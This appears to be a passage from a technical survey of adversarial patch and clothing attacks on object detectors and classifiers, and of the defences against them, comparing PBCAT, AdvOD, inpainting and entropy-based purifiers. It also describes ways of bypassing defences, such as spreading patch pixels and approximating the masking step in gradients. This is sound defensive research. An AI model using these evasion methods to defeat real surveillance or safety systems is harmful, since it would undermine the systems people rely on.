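Li and colleagues trained their detectors on COCO, which has 118,287 training photographs and 80 object classes, and tested them mainly on people. They pasted AdvPatch, the patch attack of Thys and colleagues, onto photographs from the Inria Person dataset. The other two attacks are clothing patterns. AdvTexture is the repeating pattern of Hu and colleagues, and AdvCaT resembles ordinary camouflage. For these, they rendered a 3D figure wearing the pattern in front of 130 background scenes. All attacks were white-box and adaptive.

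Six of the defences in the table are purifiers. FNC and APE suppress abnormal values inside the network, UDF surrounds the image with a trained frame, and AD-YOLO trains the detector to find patches as well as objects. MTD is an older form of adversarial training with whole-image noise and an ordinary backbone. The figures are AP50 in per cent for Faster R-CNN:

| Defence | Type | Clean photographs | AdvPatch | Clean renderings | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
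|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.2 | 37.3 | 86.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| LGS | purifier | 95.9 | 24.1 | 86.4 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| SAC | purifier | 96.2 | 57.1 | 85.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| EPGF | purifier | 95.1 | 43.2 | 86.7 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| Jedi | purifier | 92.3 | 64.4 | 88.1 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| PatchZero | purifier | 96.2 | 38.5 | 79.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| NAPGuard | purifier | 96.1 | 47.0 | 81.1 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
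| FNC | feature filter | 96.8 | 53.0 | 81.9 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| APE | feature filter | 96.2 | 47.9 | 81.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| UDF | frame | 69.1 | 19.3 | 84.9 | 2.2 | 5.8 |
| AD-YOLO | patch detection | 90.0 | 39.0 | 90.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| MTD | adversarial training | 92.3 | 54.6 | 89.4 | 1.4 | 34.5 |
| AdvOD | adversarial training | 95.9 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | adversarial training | 95.4 | 77.6 | 92.5 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

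PBCAT more than doubles AP50 against AdvPatch and lowers it by 0.8 points on clean photographs. The difference is larger against clothing attacks, where every defence without adversarial training scores 6% or less. AdvCaT still lowers PBCAT's AP50 from 92.5% to 56.4%, so the defence is only partial.

Some of the paper's statements do not match its tables. Li and colleagues name SAC, at 57.1%, as the best defence against AdvPatch without adversarial training, but Jedi has 64.4%. They also write that training on whole-image noise outperformed all the defences without adversarial training. AdvOD did so on clothing, but SAC and Jedi both beat it against AdvPatch. PBCAT's score against AdvTexture is 60.2% in the main results and 63.3% in two tables that test its components. Either figure puts PBCAT far ahead, but given this discrepancy, a three-point difference between two variants is weak evidence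 that one is better.

For a test on all 80 COCO classes, Li and colleagues optimised a small square patch for each object with 200 PGD steps. AP50 under this attack was 18.4% with standard training, 30.7% with AdvOD and 37.8% with PBCAT. They repeated all four attacks on the other two detectors, with fainter and smaller training patches:

| Detector | Training | Small patches on COCO | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
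|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | Standard | 17.6 | 53.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| FCOS | AdvOD | 26.7 | 29.9 | 30.1 | 17.7 |
| FCOS | PBCAT | 27.8 | 58.0 | 55.1 | 26.0 |
| DN-DETR | Standard | 7.3 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| DN-DETR | AdvOD | 32.0 | 23.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| DN-DETR | PBCAT | 32.7 | 56.3 | 16.8 | 56.8 |

PBCAT has the highest score in every column, but its benefit varies widely. FCOS with no defence already reaches 53.9% against AdvPatch, so PBCAT adds only four points there, while AdvOD makes the detector much worse. On the small COCO patches, PBCAT leads AdvOD by about one point on both FCOS and DN-DETR, compared with seven on Faster R-CNN. Of the two clothing patterns, AdvCaT does more damage to FCOS and AdvTexture does more to DN-DETR. A defender who uses a different detector has to repeat the tests rather than rely on the Faster R-CNN results.

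Attackers without access to the PBCAT-trained detector did much worse against it. Patches from the transfer attack T-SEA, optimised on the undefended Faster R-CNN, cut that detector's AP50 to 31.7%, but the PBCAT-trained detector still scored 90.9%. With naturalistic patches, the undefended detector scored 54.4% and the PBCAT-trained one 86.3%.

### Which parts of PBCAT matter

Li and colleagues removed parts of PBCAT to measure what each contributes. The table also includes AdvOD for comparison because AdvOD trains on whole-image noise alone, although it differs from PBCAT in other settings too, such as the number of passes per batch.

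| Training attack (Faster R-CNN) | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Square patches only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Noise only (AdvOD) | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Noise and square patches | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| Noise and a random half of the sub-patches | 59.0 | 14.2 | 47.0 |
| Noise and the half with the largest gradients (PBCAT) | 77.6 | 60.2 or 63.3 | 56.4 |

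Training on patches alone gives no protection, even against patches, although it worked well for classifiers. The difference may be because the classifier methods let patch pixels take any value, while PBCAT limits how far they can change.

Adding square patches to the noise helps against AdvPatch but seems to weaken the detector against clothing, where noise alone does better. The large improvement on clothing comes from choosing sub-patches by gradient. Splitting the patch is not enough, because using a random half of the sub-patches gives the lowest AdvTexture score of all the variants with noise.

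Li and colleagues tested whether bigger training patches improve robustness to adversarial clothing, using a coarser division into 16 sub-patches. Making the square 1.5 times as wide raised AP50 against AdvPatch from 78.3% to 80.4%, but lowered it against AdvCaT from 46.2% to 38.5%. Doubling the width lowered AP50 to 63.4% against AdvPatch, and from 50.8% to 24.6% against AdvTexture. For the 60-by-160-pixel person, the double-width square has sides of 97 pixels, so it is wider than the box, and it has 97% of the box's area before the program drops half of the square. Li and colleagues suspect that such a patch destroys too much information about the object, and that the model may lack the capacity to learn from what remains.

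The results are sensitive to the other settings too. Keeping 30% of the sub-patches instead of half lowered the score against AdvPatch to 51.3%, and keeping 70% lowered the score against AdvTexture to 19.0%. Treating every pixel as its own sub-patch gave the best result against AdvCaT (59.4%) but only 20.4% against AdvTexture. These comparisons use the same three attacks as the main results, so the chosen settings may work better against those attacks than against new ones.

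### Repeated rounds of attack and retraining

After a defender retrains a detector, an attacker can optimise a new patch against it. Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) repeated this exchange with YOLOv10 in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*. They call the original detector order 0 and a patch optimised against it order 1. Retraining on that patch produces a detector of order 1, a patch optimised against that detector has order 2, and so on up to a detector of order 5.

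In each round, the detector trained for 100 epochs on COCO, and each person had a 0.25 probability of having a patch pasted onto them. Bayer and colleagues warn that if patches are too common in training, the detector learns to treat the patch as part of a person and reports people who are not there. The patches did not change during a training run, so the procedure is closer to that of Lee and colleagues, who trained on a stored set of patches, than to PBCAT, which changes its patches on every pass.

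The experiment had four versions. Each round produced either one new patch or three, and the detector trained either on only the newest patches or on all patches so far. The score is average precision for people, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which is stricter than AP50. On clean images, it was 0.59 before retraining and stayed at 0.58 or 0.59 during retraining.

Any patch hides part of a person, so Bayer and colleagues first pasted on plain grey squares, which lowered the original detector's score to 0.52. They then measured how much further the optimised patches lowered it. In the version with one new patch per round and no older patches, the further loss averaged 0.10 and was at most 0.16, giving scores of about 0.42 and 0.36. Every retrained detector withstood patches of order 1 better than the original did, but patches from later rounds did more damage on average.

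Using three new patches per round improved the results but exposed another weakness. A detector of order 2 did worse against patches of order 1 than the detector of order 1 had, and the same happened in later rounds. Retraining on new patches had undone some of the protection against the previous ones. Keeping all the earlier patches in the training set solved this, and detectors from later rounds then tended to do better overall. However, new patches still lowered their scores more than grey squares did, so retraining recovered only part of the loss.

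The exchange can also produce patches that work better against other detectors. Bayer and colleagues tested the patches on 21 ordinary YOLO detectors, from versions 9 to 12. In the variants of the experiment that kept all earlier patches, the patches tended to become more effective against these detectors with each round, though not steadily. Each new patch took about 3.5 hours to optimise on one graphics card.

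The detectors' weakness may be partly due to a mismatch in patch size. The training patches measured 75 to 90% of the shorter side of the person's box, while those in the main test measured 50%. The experiment therefore shows the limits of retraining on fixed patches, but not that a method like PBCAT would fail in the same way.

### The cost in clean accuracy

PBCAT's loss of 0.8 points on clean Inria photographs is a poor guide to its cost in other uses. AdvOD loses only 0.3 points on those photographs, yet it loses 12.9 points on COCO. The Inria test has one class, people, on which the undefended detector already scores 96.2%, so it is too easy to reveal much damage. COCO has 80 classes and many small objects. Li, Chen and Hu give these AP50 figures for COCO, with an attack that changes each pixel by up to 4/255:

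| Detector | Standard, clean | Ordinary backbone, clean | AdvOD, clean | Standard, attacked | Ordinary backbone, attacked | AdvOD, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 62.2 | 41.2 | 49.3 | 0.1 | 18.6 | 25.5 |
| FCOS | 60.9 | 35.6 | 46.6 | 1.4 | 17.7 | 25.2 |
| DN-DETR | 61.9 | 44.8 | 49.1 | 0.2 | 18.4 | 27.7 |

AdvOD lowers clean AP50 by 13 to 14 points, about a fifth to a quarter of the original score. Adversarial training without the robust backbone (called "ordinary backbone" here) lowers it by 17 to 25 points.

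Adversarial training reduces clean accuracy proportionally most for small objects. On clean images, Faster R-CNN's average precision over the stricter range of IoU thresholds fell from 24.3% to 15.0% for small objects (a 38% loss) and from 52.6% to 40.7% for large ones (a 23% loss). The other two detectors show the same pattern. A detector used to watch people at a distance would therefore lose a larger share of its accuracy than the average across all object sizes.

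Li and colleagues acknowledge that PBCAT slightly reduces clean accuracy, but they give no clean score for COCO. PBCAT scores 37.8% under the small-patch attack, so its clean score is probably at least that high. The closest comparison is AdvOD's 49.3%, because PBCAT starts from the same kind of robust backbone and also trains on whole-image noise. Training on patches as well could lower PBCAT's clean score, so anyone who wants to detect other objects besides people should measure it before using the method.

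Zhang and colleagues put their own purifier in front of the AdvOD version of Faster R-CNN and report a much smaller loss, from 37.4% to 34.9% average precision on COCO. But Li, Chen and Hu report 29.9% for AdvOD with a ResNet-50 backbone and no purifier, and a purifier is unlikely to add five points on clean images. The 34.9% is closer to Li, Chen and Hu's results with ConvNeXt-T, a newer backbone, so the two papers' figures may come from different models.

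The number of passes over each batch gives the trainer some control over the cost. Li, Chen and Hu varied it for Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC:

| Passes per batch | Clean AP50 | Attacked AP50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 80.4 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 75.7 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 69.7 | 32.2 |
| 6 | 64.7 | 31.1 |

Training with two passes raises the detector's accuracy under attack by almost 26 points and lowers its clean accuracy by less than five. Going from two passes to four adds another six and a half points under attack but lowers clean accuracy by another six. At six passes, both scores fall. AdvOD's default of four gives the highest robustness, but a defender who needs clean accuracy might reasonably choose two.

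Bayer et al. and Lee et al. trained detectors on fixed patches. These detectors kept nearly all their clean accuracy but remained vulnerable to new patches. A small drop in clean accuracy may therefore indicate that the training attack was too weak, and it is poor evidence of a good defence unless the detector is also tested against newly optimised patches.

### Whether the loss is unavoidable

Researchers disagree about whether the loss of clean accuracy is inherent in robustness or a fault of current training methods. Li and colleagues call it an open question for physical attacks.

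The loss in clean accuracy can be unavoidable. Suppose a model has to tell two classes apart using one strong cue and 100 weak ones. The strong cue is right 90% of the time and the attacker cannot change it. Each weak cue is a noisy number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of +0.3 for one class and −0.3 for the other. If the noise is independent, the mean of all 100 has a standard deviation of 0.1, so its sign gives the right class 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every weak cue by 0.6 can swap the two averages, and a model that relies on these cues is then wrong 99.9% of the time. A model that uses only the strong cue is right 90% of the time with or without the attack. No training method can combine 99.9% on clean inputs with 90% under attack, because an attacked example of one class looks just like a clean example of the other whose strong cue is wrong.

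This example fits whole-image noise better than patches. Noise can alter every cue at once, but a patch leaves the pixels around it unchanged, and a human observer still sees the person holding it. The image therefore still contains the information needed for a correct detection, which suggests that a detector could in principle be both accurate and robust. If so, the loss of clean accuracy would come from limited data, limited model capacity or the training method. The results of Rao and colleagues support this explanation, since the classifiers they trained against patches lost almost no clean accuracy.

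Most measurements of the loss in clean accuracy concern whole-image noise on classifiers, where the loss persists. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust classifiers with ordinary ones. On ImageNet, with a perturbation bound of 4/255, the robust models had clean accuracies of 50 to 84%, compared with 93.58% for the reference model. Part of that gap could come from older or smaller networks, so the benchmark also compares each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar architecture. A substantial loss remains in that comparison.

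The drop in clean accuracy nevertheless depends on the method. *TASER* (2026) adds a term to the training loss that makes a classifier's output change more smoothly. Across five kinds of adversarial training, this term raised robustness by 6.32 points on average and lowered clean accuracy by 0.49 points, which was too small to distinguish from zero in that experiment.

*Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) reports a larger difference between methods, for models that recognise a location from a photograph. One such model, trained with the new method (ARAFT), ranked the right place first for 47.3% of attacked photographs and lost 4.6 points on clean ones. Plain adversarial training reached only 21.7% when allowed to lose up to ten points on clean photographs. It eventually reached 56.1%, but overtook ARAFT only after losing 14.3 clean points.

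AdvOD gives similar evidence for detectors. Replacing ResNet-50 with ConvNeXt-T raised Faster R-CNN's AP50 on COCO from 49.3% to 55.4% on clean images and from 25.5% to 32.4% under attack. Moving some computation from the detection modules to the backbone raised both again, to 56.5% and 33.3%. Better choices of method and network can therefore recover part of the measured loss in clean accuracy. No model in these experiments combines high robustness with the clean accuracy of the best ordinary model, so it is unclear how much of the remaining loss is unavoidable.

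## Non-blind and blind inpainting: the two problems and the first experiment

Purification, the other family of defences, has to find the patch and then replace it. Hayes (2018), in *On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking*, studied the two tasks separately by testing one defence that is given the patch's location and another that has to find it. The survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) lists Hayes's work as the first patch defence based on inpainting. Hayes tested image classifiers, so the results apply to object detectors only in part.

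### A patch as a watermark

Hayes compared an adversarial patch to a visible watermark, such as a logo across a stock photograph. In both cases someone has replaced part of a picture with pixels that do not belong to it:

$$x'=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot p$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $p$ the patch, and $m$ the mask (1 inside the patch, 0 elsewhere). Research on photo restoration uses the same equation, so a defender can borrow restoration methods. For example, *VCNet* (2020), an inpainting model, defines a damaged photograph this way, with $p$ as whatever contaminates it.

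In non-blind inpainting, the program receives the damaged image $x'$ and the mask $m$, and only has to fill the hole. In blind inpainting, it receives only $x'$ and has to work out $m$ as well. The terms are older than patch attacks. *Restoration of Images Corrupted by Impulse Noise and Mixed Gaussian Impulse Noise* (2013) describes a blind method that alternates between inpainting the image using the current estimate of the mask and revising the mask to fit the result.

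Blind inpainting is harder because a mask that is too small leaves part of the damage in the picture, and one that is too large makes the program destroy good pixels. The loss of quality can be modest when the damage is random. In *Can fully convolutional networks perform well for general image restoration problems?* (2016), a blind method restored a photograph with 80% of its pixels missing to a quality of 28.74 decibels, compared with 29.65 for a non-blind method (higher is closer to the original). Hayes found a much larger loss for big patches.

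A defence also has a different goal from photo restoration. The classifier must give the repaired image the same label as the original, even if the repair does not look right. Hayes therefore chose a fast inpainting method over a more faithful one.

### Filling a hole from its edge

The method comes from Telea (2004), in *An Image Inpainting Technique Based on the Fast Marching Method*. It fills the hole one pixel at a time, from the edge inwards. Each known pixel $v$ near the missing pixel $u$ supplies an estimate of the brightness at $u$, and the program takes a weighted average:

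$$I(u)=\frac{\sum_{v} w(u,v)\,\big[I(v)+\nabla I(v)\cdot(u-v)\big]}{\sum_{v} w(u,v)}$$

$I(v)$ is the brightness at $v$, and the gradient $\nabla I(v)$ is the rate at which brightness changes there. The expression in square brackets is the brightness $u$ would have if brightness kept changing at that rate from $v$ to $u$. This first-order estimate extends gradual changes in shading into the hole.

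The weight is a product of three factors:

$$w(u,v)=\frac{(u-v)\cdot N}{\|u-v\|}\times\frac{1}{\|u-v\|^{2}}\times\frac{1}{1+|T(u)-T(v)|}$$

$N$ is the direction that points straight into the hole, and $T$ is the distance from the hole's original edge, negative outside the hole. The first factor gives more weight to neighbours directly behind $u$ as the filling moves inwards, the second to close neighbours, and the third to neighbours whose $T$ is similar to that of $u$.

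Suppose the hole has a vertical left edge and $u$ is the first missing pixel in its row. Three known neighbours lie in the column to the left of $u$. Brightness rises by 10 per pixel towards the right. It falls by 15 per pixel downwards at the upper neighbour and by 10 at the lower one. All three neighbours differ from $u$ by one pixel in depth, so the third factor is 0.5 for each.

| Neighbour | Brightness | Change on the way to $u$ | Estimate for $u$ | Weight |
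|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 100 | +10 | 110 | 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.50 |
| Upper left | 120 | +10 − 15 = −5 | 115 | 0.71 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.18 |
| Lower left | 90 | +10 + 10 = +20 | 110 | 0.71 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.18 |

The new pixel gets (0.50 × 110 + 0.18 × 115 + 0.18 × 110) / 0.86, or about 111. Without the gradients, the same weights would give 102, and the shading would stop rising at the edge of the hole. The program then treats $u$ as known and moves on to the missing pixel nearest the original edge. In practice it uses all known pixels within a radius of 3 to 10, and repeats the calculation for each colour channel.

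Telea repaired an 800 by 600 pixel image with about 15% of its pixels missing in under three seconds on an 800 MHz computer. The method is now part of OpenCV, a free computer vision library. Its main weakness is that it blurs holes more than 10 to 15 pixels thick, because it fills the pixels deep inside using values it has already estimated. Even a small patch is thicker than that. A square patch covering 2% of a 299 by 299 pixel image is 42 pixels wide.

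### Results with a known mask

Hayes attacked three classifiers on 400 random photographs from ImageNet, using two digital attacks. One was LaVAN, from *LaVAN: Localized and Visible Adversarial Noise* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018). In the form Hayes used, it optimises a square of noise for one image and one position. The other makes a universal patch that can still work when printed. Hayes made one version that produced the label "toaster" and one that produced "golf ball".

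A non-targeted attack stops as soon as the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack continues until the classifier gives a chosen wrong label with a set confidence, here 0.90 or 0.99. The table shows the results for non-targeted LaVAN on the classifier VGG-19. The attack success rate is for the undefended classifier, and "recovered" is the share of attacked images on which the repair restored the right label.

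| Patch area | Attack success rate | Recovered | Repair time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 97.0% | 99.0% | 6 ms |
| 5% | 99.5% | 93.5% | 10 ms |
| 10% | 100% | 88.0% | 15 ms |
| 25% | 100% | 68.5% | 30 ms |

A blurry fill is evidently good enough for a classifier when the patch is small. The strength of the attack hardly matters, because the repair discards every pixel of the patch. On VGG-19, recovery was 88.0% for a 10% LaVAN patch and 68.5% for a 25% patch, whether the attack was non-targeted or targeted at either of two confidence levels. The remaining errors come from losing the part of the picture that the patch replaced.

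Results varied more for universal patches. When the patch covered a quarter of the picture, the defence recovered over 68% of images only for LaVAN. For the golf-ball patch on ResNet-101, it recovered 44.2%. Hayes summarises the recovery rate at this size as over 68%, without limiting the claim to LaVAN.

Clean images are unaffected in this experiment only because they come with an empty mask, so the program has no pixels to fill. The mask therefore indicates whether there is an attack, which a real defence has to determine for itself.

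Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, call a known mask an unlikely scenario, because the threat is over once the defender knows where the patch is. A mask can still be available when a person has time to look for the patch. Utrecht University's *Digital Image Inpainting* describes human operators who mark the damage by hand, and an investigator could do the same with a visible patch in recorded footage. The operator of a fixed camera could also mask a suspicious poster on a wall. Neither approach works when a live camera films a patch on someone's shirt.

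The known mask is most useful in testing. A researcher who pastes patches into images knows where they are, and can run the inpainting step with the true mask to measure how well the defence would work with a perfect locator. If the score is high with the true mask but low with the defence's own mask, the locator needs to be improved. If both scores are low, the filling method is inadequate or the patch has hidden too much of the object.

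The score is an upper bound only for one filling method and one set of patch positions, and it assumes that the attacker controls nothing outside the mask. In *Markpainting*, Khachaturov, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) altered images so that a learned inpainting model added visible content of their choosing when someone tried to edit the images. An attacker who can also change the area around a patch might therefore influence what a learned model paints in place of the patch, even if the mask is perfect.

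### Finding the patch with a saliency map

Hayes's blind defence relies on a saliency map, which scores each pixel by its influence on the classifier's output. In a natural image, the influential pixels are fairly spread out. A patch has to influence the output more than the rest of the image does, so Hayes expected it to appear on the map as an unusually dense cluster of influential pixels.

The defence computes the map by guided backpropagation. It works backwards through the network from the score of the predicted label to the pixels, as in an ordinary gradient calculation. At each ReLU, a unit that passes on positive values and outputs zero for negative ones, it discards the signal if either the unit's original input or the signal coming back is negative. The signal that reaches the pixels is mostly evidence for the predicted label.

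The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Classify the image and compute the saliency map for the predicted label.
2. Mark every pixel whose saliency exceeds a threshold $\mu$.
3. Close small holes in the marked areas. The program first expands each area slightly (dilation) and then shrinks it again (erosion), using a square of 2 by 2 pixels.
4. Delete any connected area smaller than a second threshold $\phi$.
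5. Close holes again to get the final mask.
6. Set all the pixels under the mask to zero and classify the image again.

A single row of pixels shows what steps 3 and 4 do. Suppose the marks are 1 1 0 1 0 0 0 1. Expanding each mark by one pixel to the right joins the first three marks, and shrinking the areas again gives 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 1. If $\phi$ is 2, step 4 deletes the lone mark on the far right, and the mask covers the first four pixels.

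Step 6 blanks the region instead of repainting it, so blind inpainting is strictly speaking a masking method. The choice probably matters little for ordinary objects and small patches. *Jujutsu* (Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2021) also located patches with saliency maps, and on ImageNet its classifier was right on 77.5% of attacked images after repainting the region and 75.2% after blanking it. The difference was much larger for recognising celebrities, at 64.6% after repainting and 48.1% after blanking.

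### Results without a mask

The next table shows the percentage of attacked images that each defence recovered on VGG-19. Both attacks are targeted with a confidence of 0.90.

| Patch area | LaVAN, known mask | LaVAN, blind | Toaster patch, known mask | Toaster patch, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 99.2 | 98.0 | 97.1 | 95.9 |
| 5% | 93.4 | 93.4 | 92.1 | 76.1 |
| 10% | 88.0 | 67.2 | 88.7 | 53.8 |
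| 25% | 68.5 | 15.3 | 66.2 | 9.0 |

For patches of 2%, the blind defence does about one percentage point worse than the non-blind one. At 25%, the non-blind defence still recovers about two thirds of the images, while the blind defence recovers very few. Some of this difference may be due to blanking instead of repainting, but most is probably due to poor masks. The blind defence also takes longer, usually 0.2 to 0.4 seconds per image, which is too slow for live video.

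Weak attacks are harder to find than strong ones. Against non-targeted LaVAN, the blind defence recovered only 63.0% of images at 2% and 13.6% at 25%. Hayes attributes this to the defence's need for a strong gradient signal. A non-targeted attack stops as soon as the wrong label is slightly ahead of the right one, so the patch has little more influence than the object itself. An attacker can therefore weaken this defence by aiming for a less confident error.

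The blind defence also damages clean images, because their most influential pixels usually belong to the object. Hayes reports that it causes 12% of clean images to be misclassified and lowers VGG-19's accuracy from 74.2% to 65.4%, about the level of the much smaller VGG-11. These figures are consistent if the 12% refers to images that the classifier previously got right, since 88% of 74.2% is 65.3%.

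Naseer and colleagues repeated the test on all 50,000 validation images with a different classifier, Inception v3, and measured a far larger loss. The defence lowered clean accuracy from 75.61% to 52.77%. The defended classifier did better, at 67.70%, when a LaVAN patch covered 2% of the image, because the patch draws the mask away from the object that the defence would otherwise blank. If patches rarely appeared in a camera's view, the classifier would run at the lower clean accuracy on almost every frame.

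### Whether saliency shows influence

Another study casts doubt on the idea behind the blind defence. Karmon and colleagues examined which pixels they would have to change to undo their own attack. In their examples, these pixels often lay as much outside the patch as inside it, and in some cases the gradients barely highlighted the patch. They concluded that the network does not usually identify the patch as the main cause of its error. They used ordinary gradients and showed only a few images, so this doesn't contradict the 98% recovery that Hayes measured. But it suggests that the defence's success depends on the kind of saliency map it uses.

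In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and recomputed the maps. Ordinary gradient maps changed, but maps from guided backpropagation, the method Hayes used, stayed almost the same even when all the learned weights were gone. They closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that needs no training.

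The dense cluster on a patch may therefore come partly from the patch's sharp, busy texture rather than from its influence on the label. If so, a naturalistic patch with smooth shading would be harder to find, however strongly it affected the classifier. A clean image of a brick wall or a striped shirt could also set off a false alarm, though Hayes tested neither case.

The algorithm starts from a predicted label, but after a successful hiding attack a detector has no box on the person from which to trace the gradients. *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (Mu, 2024) avoids this problem by using video. The defence compares the detector's raw output with its output half a second earlier. If the difference is large, guided backpropagation finds the pixels that contributed most to it, and the defence paints over them in a neutral colour.

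On dashcam videos with digitally inserted patches, the defence raised the AP50 of the detector YOLOv5 from 0.22 to 0.36, while clean AP50 fell only from 0.46 to 0.44. The drop on clean videos is small because the defence skips the masking step when consecutive outputs agree. But it flagged only 52% of attacked frames with small patches, and it relies on an earlier frame without a patch. Mu did not test an attacker who knows about the comparison.

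### Spreading the attack out

Hayes then tried to defeat the blind defence with an attacker who knew the algorithm but had to estimate its thresholds. Running LaVAN directly on the defended classifier did not work, because the attack stopped receiving useful gradients as soon as the patch became influential enough for the defence to mask it.

The solution was to break up the patch. The attack still changed 2% of the image's pixels, but it picked them at random from a larger area and removed any clumps. Each influential spot was then too small to survive the deletion of small areas in step 4. The table gives the results for targeted LaVAN on VGG-19 at a confidence of 0.90:

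| Area over which the pixels are spread | Attack success rate, no defence | Recovered by the blind defence |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (solid patch) | 71.1% | 98.0% |
| 5% | 70.8% | 91.2% |
| 10% | 72.3% | 73.3% |
| 25% | 74.1% | 29.9% |
| 100% | 80.5% | 4.6% |

Spreading the same number of pixels over the whole image cut recovery from 98.0% to 4.6% and made the attack slightly stronger. Lowering $\phi$ would let the defence catch smaller spots, but the defence would then blank more details in clean images.

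The full version of this attack suits someone who can edit every pixel, such as a person uploading an image file to an online service. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) point out in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* that a physical attacker usually modifies one object with stickers or paint, and that the object may fill only a small part of the image. A person who measures 60 by 160 pixels in a 416-pixel-square image takes up 5.5% of it. At about that area, the blind defence recovered 91.2% of images. Someone close to the camera could fill 25% of the image, and at that area the defence recovered 29.9%.

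Printing would weaken the attack further, since cameras do not resolve noise that varies from one pixel to the next. Karmon and colleagues found that LaVAN noise made for a single image and position stops working if it moves by one pixel. A printed version would need larger dots that work at many positions and distances. When the camera is close, those dots might be large enough for the defence to keep them in its mask. Many small stickers on a coat or a van could perhaps work when printed and still be small enough to stay out of the mask at some distances. Hayes did not test a printed version, so the 4.6% applies only to digital images.

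An attacker may not need to spread the pixels. Chiang and colleagues bypassed the defence with a solid square in the corner of the image, although Hayes had concluded that an attacker confined to a small region could not. The masking step has no useful gradient, so they ran it normally on the forward pass and treated it as if it left the image unchanged on the backward pass. With a patch covering 2% of the image, the defended classifier's accuracy was 56% against an attack that did not account for the defence and 13% against one that did. With a 4% patch, the figures were 45% and 5%.

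Naseer and colleagues attacked Inception v3 with the same approximation and succeeded on only 25.6% of images, compared with 88% without a defence. Their attack had to produce one particular wrong label, which is harder than producing any error. They also seem, from their text, to have given the defence the true mask in this test, although their table describes it as blind. The 13% is therefore more relevant to a defender who has to find the patch. A solid square is also much easier to print than scattered pixels, though Chiang and colleagues tested theirs only digitally.

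## Finding and filling a patch of unknown location: the main methods step by step

Hayes's blind defence needs a predicted label, which a successful hiding attack removes. Most later purifiers find the patch from the image alone, so each can run in front of any detector. They differ mainly in the cue they use to distinguish a patch from the rest of the image. Some compute a statistic such as entropy, some train a network on examples of patches, and others use a generative model that has learned what clean images look like.

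Nearly all the original results date from 2018 to 2024. They show how well each cue worked against the attacks of its time, and stronger patches have appeared since.

### Sharp differences between neighbouring pixels

Local gradients smoothing (LGS), which Naseer and colleagues introduced in 2018, relies on the noisy texture of early patches, where brightness jumps from one pixel to the next. It works as follows:

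1. At each pixel, take the brightness differences to the neighbours across and down, and combine them into one gradient, $\sqrt{\Delta_h^2+\Delta_v^2}$.
2. Rescale the gradients so that they run from 0 to 1 across the image. Call the result $g$.
3. Cut this map into overlapping blocks of 15 by 15 pixels, and set $g$ to zero in every block whose average is 0.1 or less.
4. Multiply each pixel by $1-\lambda g$, with $\lambda=2.3$ and $\lambda g$ capped at 1.

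Suppose the two differences at a pixel are 30 and 40, so the gradient is 50. If gradients in the image run from 0 to 250, $g$ is 0.2 and the pixel keeps 1 − 2.3 × 0.2 = 54% of its brightness. Any pixel with $g$ above about 0.43 turns black. LGS disrupts the pattern by darkening the sharpest details, so it has no separate filling step.

Step 3 leaves most ordinary outlines unchanged. An edge two pixels wide with a $g$ of 0.5, crossing an otherwise flat block, gives an average of 2 × 0.5 / 15 = 0.07, which is too low for LGS to alter the block. Patch noise fills the whole block, so the average exceeds the threshold.

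The original tests of LGS used the Inception v3 classifier on ImageNet. LGS raised accuracy from 11.0% to 70.9% on images with a LaVAN patch covering 2% of the image, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 75.6% to 71.1%.

The cue is less reliable for smoother patches. *PAD* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested LGS in front of Faster R-CNN on the Inria photographs. LGS raised AP50 from 3.8% to 96.1% against a square of noise, partly because the patch was in a corner of the image, where removing it hid nobody. Against one naturalistic patch, LGS raised AP50 only from 60.7% to 61.3%. Even patches that look nothing like a natural picture are now fairly smooth, because most attacks include the total variation term. Zheng and colleagues found LGS's darkening too weak to remove such patches, and in their benchmark they replaced the darkening with the solid fill that other defences use.

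### High entropy

Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023), in *Jedi*, used entropy, which measures how unpredictable the pixel values in a window are:

$$H=-\sum_{i} p_i\log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of pixels in the window that have value $i$. Four windows of four pixels each show how it behaves:

| Window | Pixel values | Shares | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 80, 80, 80, 80 | 1 | 0 bits |
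| Two tones | 80, 80, 200, 200 | ½, ½ | 1 bit |
| Noisy | 12, 97, 145, 230 | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 2 bits |
| Gentle shading | 80, 81, 82, 83 | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 2 bits |

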